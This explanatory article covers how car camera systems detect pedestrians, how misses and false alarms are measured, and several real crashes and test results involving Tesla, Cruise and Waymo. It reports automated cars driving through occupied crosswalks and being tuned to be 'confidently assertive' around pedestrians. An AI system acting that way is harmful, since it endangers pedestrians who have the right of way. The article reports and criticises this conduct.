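# Missed pedestrians and false detections in car cameras: two kinds of failure compared

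## How does a car's camera decide what is in front of it?

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that searches its images for vehicles, people, traffic lights and lane markings, a task called object detection. It fails in two opposite ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not report a real object, or reports it too late to act on. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the system reports an object that is not there, or reports a harmless thing as one that calls for action. Misclassification, in which the software detects an object but labels it as the wrong kind, can cause either failure. In July 2021, for example, a Tesla raised a false alarm when it mistook a low moon for an amber traffic light.

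How much harm an error can do depends on who is driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works while a human drives, and brakes by itself when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted. Driver assistance, Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, and the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). This document opened an inquiry into Tesla by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates vehicle defects. A driverless car (Level 4), such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives without human supervision within set limits, so nobody on board is ready to correct it. One car can combine these functions. In a Tesla Model S, an AEB event switches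 Full Self-Driving off, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual.

### From pixels to the brake

Suppose a woman 1.7 metres tall steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Many times a second, the car's camera produces an image, which is a grid of colour values. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) tested their detectors on street images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about two million pixels each. Nothing in the grid marks which pixels show the woman and which show the road.

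A neural network trained on many hand-labelled images turns the grid into candidate boxes. Feifel and colleagues' detector does this with three maps of the image, which show where the centre of a person is likely to lie, how tall the person is, and small corrections of position. Each candidate box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that ranks it among the candidates. The score is not necessarily a probability, so detections that score 0.8 may not be right eight times in ten.

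The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. A higher threshold removes false alarms but makes the software miss more pedestrians. In tests reported in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), one research detector missed 7% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0 and 61% at 0.75.

Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same woman. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. The remaining boxes form a list of objects for a single instant, with no information from earlier frames.

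Tracking links the woman's box to the boxes in earlier images, so that the system can estimate her position, speed and heading. Designers often make the system wait until a new object has appeared in several images before the car may act on it. The wait filters out brief false detections, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. At 30 km/h, it covers 2.5 metres in three tenths of a second.

The software uses the track and an estimate of distance to predict where the woman and the car will be over the next few seconds. The car needs 4.8 seconds to reach her. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she covers 6.7 metres in that time, which is enough to clear a lane, so a system that relies on this prediction would not brake. If she stops halfway, the system must detect the change in time to brake.

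Feifel and colleagues calculated how far away a car's camera must detect a pedestrian for an emergency brake to work at this speed. They added 12 metres of braking with a low friction coefficient of 0.3, 4 metres of travel during 0.4 seconds of processing, 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car, and a margin of 2 metres, for a total of 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in their images, which is large and easy to detect. If a detector first reports the person at 15 metres, the car still hits them under these assumptions, so the late report counts as a miss.

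Errors can enter at each of these steps:

| Step | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A parked van hides the woman from the camera | Miss |
| Class | The detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, and the software expects walking speed | Misclassification; the late reaction works as a miss |
| Threshold | The woman scores 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5 | Miss |
| Threshold | A life-size poster of a person scores 0.6 | False alarm |
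| Duplicate removal | Two people walk close together and only one box survives | Miss |
| Tracking | The system confirms the woman's track too late to brake | Miss |
| Predicted path | The software predicts that a man waiting at the kerb will step out | False alarm |

Changing the threshold cannot fix problems at the first of these steps. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, another chapter of the manual, lists camera occlusion, angle and coverage among the reasons the system may not detect an object.

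### Counting the errors

Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand around every pedestrian. The boxes rarely line up exactly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a match. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

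If a hand-drawn box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detected box of the same size lies 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match. Under that rule, the box shifted by 20 pixels doesn't match the hand-drawn one, so it counts as a false positive and the pedestrian also counts as missed.

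Two ratios summarise the detector's results: recall, the share of real objects it reported, and precision, the share of its reports that were right. Say ten people are in view and the detector reports nine boxes, of which seven match a person and two lie on a statue and a bollard. Recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the miss rate is the other 30%. Precision is 7 out of 9, or 78%. Either ratio alone can make a useless detector look good. In the same scene, a detector that reports only one box, on the person who is easiest to find, has 100% precision but 10% recall.

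These counts only loosely reflect how much an error matters on the road. Feifel and colleagues object that the standard test treats very different false positives alike, and they sort them into three groups. Scale errors are boxes placed on a real person but drawn at the wrong size. Localisation errors are boxes near a person that don't overlap the person enough. "Ghost detections", a term borrowed from radar, are boxes unrelated to any person, and Feifel and colleagues expect these to disturb an automated car most. If a car brakes for a person whose box is slightly too large, it has done the right thing, although the benchmark records a false positive. They also complain that the most common benchmark can leave out people standing directly in front of the car, who matter most to a driver.

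Such tests also don't measure how long the detector loses a person, because they score images one at a time. Losing someone for one image and finding them again in the next makes almost no difference, but if the detector loses them for a full second, a car at 30 km/h travels more than eight metres in that time.

### Why distance is harder than direction

A camera measures direction directly, because each pixel corresponds to one line of sight. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a plausible value for a car, an error of one pixel shifts the estimated position of a person 20 metres away by one centimetre sideways. The image does not measure distance directly, because everything along a line of sight falls on the same pixel. A small object nearby and a large one far away can look identical. Software with one camera has to infer distance, which it can do in three main ways.

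Known size is the most obvious cue to distance. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) gives the formula as distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a woman of 1.7 metres who fills 170 pixels is 20 metres away. But the software does not have her real height. In *Perceiving Humans*, Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) calculated that the natural variation in human height alone causes an expected error of about 1 metre at 20 metres. The error grows in proportion to distance, and no better method of estimating distance from a person's size can remove it. They considered this accurate enough for many purposes, but it looks worse for children. A child of 1.2 metres at the same spot fills 120 pixels, and software that uses an adult height of 1.7 metres puts the child 28 metres away, beyond the 22 metres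 at which the emergency brake has to act. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) avoids the problem for vehicles by measuring US number plates, whose dimensions are fixed by regulation, but pedestrians wear nothing comparable.

If the road is flat and the camera's height is known, the software can estimate the woman's distance from where her feet meet the road, without knowing her size. The distance equals focal length × camera height ÷ the number of pixels between her feet and the horizon. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, her feet appear 140 pixels below the horizon at 20 metres and 35 pixels below it at 80 metres. An error of one pixel therefore shifts the estimate by 14 centimetres at 20 metres and by more than 2 metres at 80 metres. According to the survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), the error grows with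 the square of the distance even when the calibration is perfect.

The method also depends on the car staying level. If the nose dips by one degree, as it may under braking, the whole scene moves up by about 35 pixels, and software that ignores the dip places the woman at 27 metres instead of 20. Van Dijk and de Croon tested how a neural network handles this. They pasted cars into street images and fed them to MonoDepth, a research network that estimates distance from single pictures. When they changed only a car's size, the estimate did not change. When they changed only its vertical position, the estimate still tracked the distance but was slightly too high. The network had evidently learned the road-plane method, and it corrected for only part of the camera's tilt. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network treated both as flat road surface. This was one network, and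 newer ones may rely on other cues, but MonoDepth had not been programmed to ignore size, and its accuracy scores did not show the problem.

The third cue is the change in a box's size over time, which requires tracking. If the woman's box grows from 170 to 179 pixels in a tenth of a second, the car will reach her in about 1.9 seconds, whatever her height. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* lists this growth rate among the standard cues. It works best at close range. At 60 metres and a speed of 36 km/h, the box grows by only about one pixel in a tenth of a second, which is no more than its usual jitter.

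### What the software found, what the screen showed, what the car did

Detecting a pedestrian, displaying one to the driver and responding to one are separate functions, though accounts of incidents often treat them as one. If no pedestrian appears on the dashboard display, the car may still have detected one, and if one does appear, the car was not necessarily about to brake. Tesla cautions in its manual that the display "may not be a holistic representation" of what Full Self-Driving takes into account, and that the system uses camera data the display may not show. NHTSA also distinguishes the three functions in its inquiry, which covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas and concerns, among other things, drivers' allegations that cars ran red lights. The agency is examining the system's capability to "detect, display to the driver, and respond appropriately to traffic signals".

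A fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows that a car can detect what is in front of it and still not act. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged, a Level 2 system that used forward radar as well as cameras, drove through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people who were beside it, not crossing the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected a stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian. A benchmark for detectors would have counted this as a success, but the car didn't warn the driver of them or apply its emergency brakes. The driver was reaching for his phone and had been pressing the accelerator, and the parties dispute whether that had disabled automatic emergency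 braking.

### When one network does the whole job

When a system works in separate steps, engineers can inspect what passes from one step to the next and find the one that failed. Tesla has replaced these steps with a single network that goes from camera images to driving, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has acknowledged that the older, modular approach was much easier to debug.

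This kind of end-to-end network can still draw boxes for a display. Developers can train it to detect objects and plan the drive at the same time by minimising a sum such as perception error + β × planning error, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives for one such system. The number β sets how much weight the driving plan gets relative to the boxes. The network produces both from the same inner layers, but it need not use the boxes to make the plan. The car can therefore brake because of a pattern that never becomes a box. The driver then experiences phantom braking, with no visible cause on the road and perhaps none on the screen. The car can also display a pedestrian who does not affect the plan.

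In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) point out that such extra outputs do not identify the internal features the planner used. They looked for those features in a small research model with one front camera. They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into separate components, then edited the images, for instance by changing a traffic light, to see which components responded. When they turned single components up or down, the planned braking and steering changed too, which is much better evidence of what caused the car's behavior than a box on a screen. They also found that the image accounted for only about a third of the variation in these components, including its interactions with the intended route and the car's recent motion. The rest came from the route and motion alone. If production systems resemble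 this model, some braking will not be a response to any object that a screen could display.

A less demanding check is to use a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes heat maps as limited for driving because they show only the most prominent factor when several act together.

Understanding AI reports that Waymo also trains its system end to end, though its driverless cars keep a separate module that combines camera and lidar (laser ranging) data and divides the scene into objects. Engineers can compare that module's output with what was on the street. But the part of the system that chooses the car's action also receives input from a second model, which interprets the scene as a whole, so a sudden stop may not be a response to any object the module identified.

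## What happened when cars failed to stop for people who were crossing?

When a car does not stop for someone crossing the road, its software may have missed the person or misclassified them. The software may also have detected the person in time but not yielded, in which case a better detector would not have helped.

The table lists six cases, all from California, where Waymo and its former rival Cruise have both run driverless cars. The last column gives the step that failed, as far as public evidence shows. Tesla's system uses only cameras, while nearly all other companies developing automated cars also use radar and laser sensors, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

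| Place and date | System | Sensors | Marked crossing? | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2023 | Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta (Level 2) | Cameras | Yes | Detected, did not yield |
| San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | Cruise robotaxi (Level 4) | Cameras, radar, lidar | Not stated by NHTSA | Unknown before the impact; wrong response after it |
| San Francisco, December 2024 | Waymo robotaxis (Level 4) | Cameras, radar, lidar | Yes | Probably detected, did not yield |
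| Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | Waymo robotaxi (Level 4) | Cameras, radar, lidar | No | None, according to Waymo; an SUV hid the child |
| Noe Valley, San Francisco, 28 August 2026 | Waymo robotaxi (Level 4) | Cameras, radar, lidar | In a crosswalk, markings not reported | None established; the car stopped |
| Vallejo, 22 October 2026 | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Level 2), according to the driver | Cameras | No, on a motorway | Unknown |

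### At crosswalks

Some encounters are alarming even when the car waits for people to cross. McFarland's *We tried Tesla's 'full self-driving.' Here's what happened* describes a 2021 ride for CNN along Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn, New York, in a Tesla Model 3 with an early version of Full Self-Driving and a driver ready to take over. When a dozen small children crossed in front of the car, McFarland was nervous because he had watched the software nearly crash into a construction site and try to turn into a stopped truck that morning. The car waited for the children to finish crossing, waited again for a cyclist, and then turned smoothly. McFarland does not mention whether the children used a marked crossing or which sensors the software relied on. The ride also included possible errors of both kinds, though neither involved the children. The car kept going at full speed towards a row of metal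 fencing, and it once braked so unexpectedly that the car behind nearly hit it.

A video from San Francisco is better evidence of a failure to yield. Whole Mars Catalog, a Twitter account that promotes Tesla, posted it on 14 May 2023. The clip, which lasts seven seconds according to Mashable's *Self-driving Tesla doesn't yield for pedestrian. Tesla fan cheers* (2023), shows a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta 11.4.1 driving through a marked crosswalk while a pedestrian is using it. Nobody was hurt. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta 11.4.1. Ignore Pedestrian On Marked Crosswalk* notes that the car's own display showed the pedestrian.

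The person who posted the clip saw the Tesla's failure to stop as progress. In the post, which Jalopnik's *No, It's Not Amazing That A Tesla Using FSD Blew Through A Crosswalk* (2023) reproduces, he argued that the car had proceeded "like a human would knowing there was enough time to do so". He later added that it had begun to slow slightly in case it needed to brake. Jalopnik objected that a pedestrian at a marked crosswalk has the right of way, whether or not a car has time to get past.

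Some part of the software must have detected the pedestrian, because they appeared on the display. The video does not show why the car kept going. The software may have predicted, as the poster believed, that the car would be clear before the pedestrian reached its lane, or the part that plans the drive may have given the pedestrian too little weight. Two news reports give some reason to suspect a design choice. In the forum post *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" sees pedestrian, chooses not to slow down*, Trollbait (2023) quotes an Ars Technica article which reported that version 11.4 had introduced new algorithms for the car's behaviour around pedestrians. ABC News reported that Tesla had programmed an earlier version to roll through stop signs at low speed, and recalled it under pressure from NHTSA.

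Driverless cars have also failed to stop for people who were crossing. In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described trying to cross a street in San Francisco (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). He filmed himself at a marked crosswalk and recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield in one week, some of them while he was stuck on a small median halfway across. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes his account and gives the road's speed limit as 35 mph (56 km/h). *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025), a post on the blog jmason.ie, repeats a figure of 70% for the share of cars that failed to stop, but that figure comes from one man's trials and cannot be used as a rate for Waymo's fleet.

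In his video, Fowler takes one step off the kerb and then stands still to see whether the car will stop. Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, as well as the speed and proximity of other vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. By standing still, Fowler had stopped giving one of those signals. The company added that a car might not stop if cars in adjacent lanes don't yield. Fowler responded that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever the person appears to intend.

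Waymo's reply suggests that the cars had detected Fowler and that the software predicted he would not cross, though the company did not confirm this for each car he filmed. The software has to make this prediction early. At 35 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 2.6 seconds, while a pedestrian walks less than 4 metres. If the software waits until someone is clearly walking into the car's lane, it will be too late to stop gently. But a car that stops for everyone near a kerb will often stop for people who never meant to cross.

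Waymo has since moved further towards not stopping. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He argued that overly passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. One pedestrian told the newspaper he was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. The car had probably tracked him well, but starting so soon leaves little room if a person stumbles or turns back.

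### The Cruise investigation

In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, exercised "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the opening document, dates from 16 October and cites four incidents. Two were crashes that injured pedestrians, which Cruise had reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a rule requiring companies to report crashes of their automated cars. The agency found the other two in videos posted online, in which Cruise cars encroached on people in crosswalks. It listed the software's driving policies among the possible causes.

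In one crash, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi hit them and trapped them for a time, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Even with a perfect detector, the robotaxi would have had very little time to respond.

On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, a car might try to pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car, and that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October. Its description did not explain whether the old software had lost track of the pedestrian or had kept track of them and pulled over anyway.

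NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case on 14 January 2025, gives the final figures. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise, and the company classed 1,113 of them as conflicts with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts, or about one in 220, ended in a collision, and three of the five caused an injury. In all five, the Cruise car "took avoiding action but was unable to avoid a collision".

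The cars took avoiding action before every impact, so the software had probably detected some hazard each time. But it may have responded late, or in some cases to another vehicle, and NHTSA did not publish when each car first detected the pedestrian. The agency also did not answer its original question about caution. It closed the investigation because the recall addressed what the cars did after a collision and because Cruise had stopped operating. It has not described the other 1,108 conflicts, which presumably include many in which a car came too close to someone without touching them.

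### Santa Monica: a child behind an SUV

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed her path from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

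A student hit by an autonomous Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica reported minor injuries, although the police initially said the collision caused none. According to the police statement in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), she had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its technology detected the girl "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also claimed, based on its own peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms that the car braked but has not published when the car detected her.

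The speeds allow a rough check of Waymo's comparison, assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared on the dry road. The car needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and would have stopped with another half a metre. A driver who hits the girl at 14 mph has braked for only 1.2 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. Waymo's comparison therefore implies that its software began to brake about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have. That is plausible, but Waymo's statement gives the model's result without its assumptions.

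This calculation also keeps the car's speed at 17 mph, but a cautious driver might have been going slower. A 15 mph school zone ended only 40 feet (12 metres) before the point where the car hit the girl. At 15 mph, the car would have needed 2.8 metres to stop. On the same assumptions, it had at least 3.2 metres, so it would have stopped before reaching her.

NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash with an *ODI Resume* (2026) that mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March named no cause, and both investigations were open at that point.

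Whether the software "missed" the girl depends on when the delay is measured from. If it is measured from the moment she set off between the cars, the software reported her too late for the car to stop, and the collision fits the broad definition of a miss. But no camera or lidar on the car could have detected her through the Suburban. The detector could add to the delay only after she came into view, and Waymo says it added practically none. If the company is right, the way to prevent this collision was to drive more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

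### Noe Valley and Vallejo: disputed and uncertain braking

On the morning of Friday 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a crosswalk on Sanchez Street in Noe Valley, San Francisco, while walking with her father, Ben Fisher. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises his account. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction as the girl stumbled, and Fisher rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Nobody disputes that it detected them. Fisher said it appeared to have done so and showed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. He believes his daughter could easily have been killed.

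Waymo says the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. This is physically plausible, because a car that has only reached 10 mph after a stop sign can stop in little more than a metre once the brakes act. But Fisher had to decide within a second or so and could not know what the software would do. A lit signal on the moving car did not reassure him, and Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people nearby.

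The Vallejo case is much harder to classify. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across the Interstate 80 motorway from the right shoulder towards the central divide. The California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's dashcam video. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the Patrol's statement, which describes "the Tesla's brakes being applied as the vehicle steered to the left". The right front of the car still struck the man, and at least one other vehicle hit him afterwards.

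The wording doesn't specify whether the 26-year-old driver, Full Self-Driving or automatic emergency braking applied the brakes. Some retellings, such as UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California*, say without evidence that the vehicle itself began to brake. Even the claim that Full Self-Driving was on comes from the driver, according to NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man*. Nine days earlier, on the same interstate, a Tesla had hit a parked patrol car, and the Tesla's driver said he had been asleep with the system on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* urges caution about his claim, which investigators had not independently confirmed, though the car's data logs could show what the system was doing.

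The reported speed is also ambiguous. Barmann reports that the car was travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) when it struck the man. Hard braking slows a car by about 18 mph every second, so if 70 mph was the speed at impact, the brakes had barely begun to work. If it was the speed before braking, the reaction may have come earlier. From 70 mph, a car needs about 61 metres to stop once the brakes take hold, plus another 31 metres for each second of delay before that. Without knowing when the man became visible to the cameras, no one can tell whether they detected him late, or promptly but with too little room left to stop.

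### Why a collision does not prove a detection failure

There is no public evidence that the software completely failed to detect the person in any of the six cases. At the two marked crossings, the evidence suggests that the cars detected someone and kept going. None of the six cases involved wrong classification, though it contributed to the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Public cases tend to make detection look better than it is, so they don't show that outright misses are rare. Onlookers can tell that a car detected someone when the person appears on its display or when it shows a yield signal. If the software misses the person completely, onlookers can film only a car that doesn't slow down, which looks the same from the pavement as a car that has decided not to yield. The companies hold the logs that would distinguish the two. NHTSA is examining detection directly in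 its investigation of Teslas in poor visibility, which includes a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023.

Crash reports filed under the Standing General Order can also inflate a count of missed pedestrians. On 26 July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's report to NHTSA lists a seriously injured pedestrian and an automated system that was switched on, so a count based on those two details would include this crash, although the Waymo never touched her. The companies also write the reports themselves. Waymo's narrative of the Santa Monica crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions hard braking but doesn't give the time of detection.

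Sometimes a person makes the error. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A child crossing from that bus would have been in danger even though the car had at first stopped correctly.

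Likewise, the absence of a collision proves little about detection. The dozen or more Waymos in Fowler's account hit nobody because he stayed out of their way, and in a Level 2 car an attentive driver can brake before a missed detection does any harm. Waymo told the US Senate that its cars had been involved in 12 times fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. This is the company's own comparison, and even if it is right, a car that rarely injures pedestrians could still regularly fail to yield to them at crosswalks.

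An investigator can attribute a collision to detection only by knowing when the person first came into the sensors' view, when the software first reported them and as what, and when the car or its driver braked. A long gap between the first two times suggests that the detector was at fault. If the software reported the person promptly but the car braked late, the fault is more likely to lie in tracking, prediction or the rules for yielding. Waymo has given its own account of this sequence for the Santa Monica collision but has not published the data behind it. In the Vallejo case, the Highway Patrol has the dashcam video, but the authorities have not said whether Full Self-Driving contributed to the death, according to *Une Tesla en mode Full Self-Driving tue un piéton de 71 ans*.

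## Which pedestrians do the systems miss, and in what conditions?

Crash reports rarely show whether a detector found the person, so the best evidence about misses comes from tests in which researchers know where every pedestrian is. These tests and a US investigation of Tesla suggest that systems are more likely to miss pedestrians in darkness, glare or fog, and when pedestrians wear some kinds of clothing, have their legs hidden or are in certain poses.

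### Dark roads

At night, a person in dark clothes reflects very little light towards the camera. The difference in brightness between their coat and the road behind them can be as small as the random noise in the image. The detector may then give the person a score below the threshold, or propose no box. Low-beam headlights point down at the road, so they light a distant pedestrian's legs better than the rest of the body.

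*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests cars, cites earlier IIHS research on automatic emergency braking (AEB) that responds to pedestrians. AEB reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but its effect on dark roads is negligible. The reduction in good light must therefore be larger than 27%. If a quarter of pedestrian crashes happened on dark roads, for example, and AEB prevented none of those, it would have to prevent 36% of the others to reach 27% overall. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so AEB is least effective in the conditions where many of these deaths occur.

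In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested whether brighter clothes or better street lighting would help AEB systems respond to pedestrians. They used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The Honda and the Mazda combine a forward camera with radar, while the Subaru uses only two cameras. Each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized mannequin crossed the track in front of it. Light towers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

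The mannequin wore all black, all white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The reflective material was retroreflective, meaning it sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright in a car's headlights. The researchers used low beams with every outfit, and tested high beams only with the all-black outfit on the unlit track. The table gives the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

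| Outfit | Added lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
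| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester hit it only once, which implies about 50 runs per car, or an average of four for each combination of outfit and lighting. Small differences between combinations may therefore be due to chance.

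More light helped when the mannequin wore black. With high beams, the CR-V's speed reduction rose from zero to 40%, and the CX-5's rose from 30% to 68%. With low beams and 20 lux of street lighting, the reductions were 39% and 84%, respectively. More light did not consistently help with the other outfits. The CR-V braked less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, and the CX-5 braked slightly less for them as the lighting improved. A white figure may stand out less under street lighting because the road and background are also brighter, but the study did not test that explanation.

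Kidd and Spivey conclude that existing hardware may be insufficient, or that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle" to handle how varied pedestrians look at night. The Forester stopped for the pedestrian in all four outfits on an unlit track with low beams, so at least one system on sale in 2023 could detect pedestrians in those conditions. But the study compared the cars only on how much they slowed for a pedestrian. A car with a very low detection threshold would do well in such a test and might also brake often when nothing is in its way.

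### Reflective clothing

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips in any lighting. The Forester's only collision was also with the mannequin wearing the strips, although the car had cut its speed by more than 80% before the impact. Road workers wear strips in a similar pattern, usually on bright orange or yellow clothing, so that drivers will notice them.

The strips work on human drivers because people can recognise a walking person from a few moving points of light, and strips on the limbs and joints move in a way that a signpost does not. Kidd said the moving strips did not have the same effect on the AEB systems and "probably confounded their sensors". But IIHS says it is not clear why the Honda and the Mazda struggled, so any more detailed explanation is conjecture.

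Reflective strips on black clothing may break up the human outline. Detectors learn from pictures in which most people have a continuous shape, with a head, a torso and legs. In headlights, the strips are far brighter than the cloth between them. If the camera shortens its exposure to reduce glare, the cloth becomes darker still, and the person appears as several separate bright bars. A detector that scores one image at a time cannot use the bars' shared motion, which lets a human driver see them as one person.

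Another possibility is that the cars' software filters the strips out. Most retroreflective objects on a road at night are signs, marker posts and lane markings, so a designer might make the software ignore them to prevent false alarms. If the software misclassifies a person wearing the strips as one of these objects, it would miss the person as a side effect of that filtering.

The jacket runs partly test these ideas, because the jacket uses retroreflective material but covers the torso as a single shape. On the unlit track, the Mazda cut its speed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for black clothes. Bright material alone therefore does not explain why the Mazda did not respond to the strips, and their layout probably mattered. The Honda did not slow for the jacket in any run, so the material itself may have been the problem for that car.

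Buyers could not have learned this from the safety ratings. In the separate night-time ratings that IIHS published before 2024, the Forester earned "superior", the highest grade, and the CR-V earned "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The mannequins in its standard tests wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a car can earn a good rating without being tested on reflective clothing.

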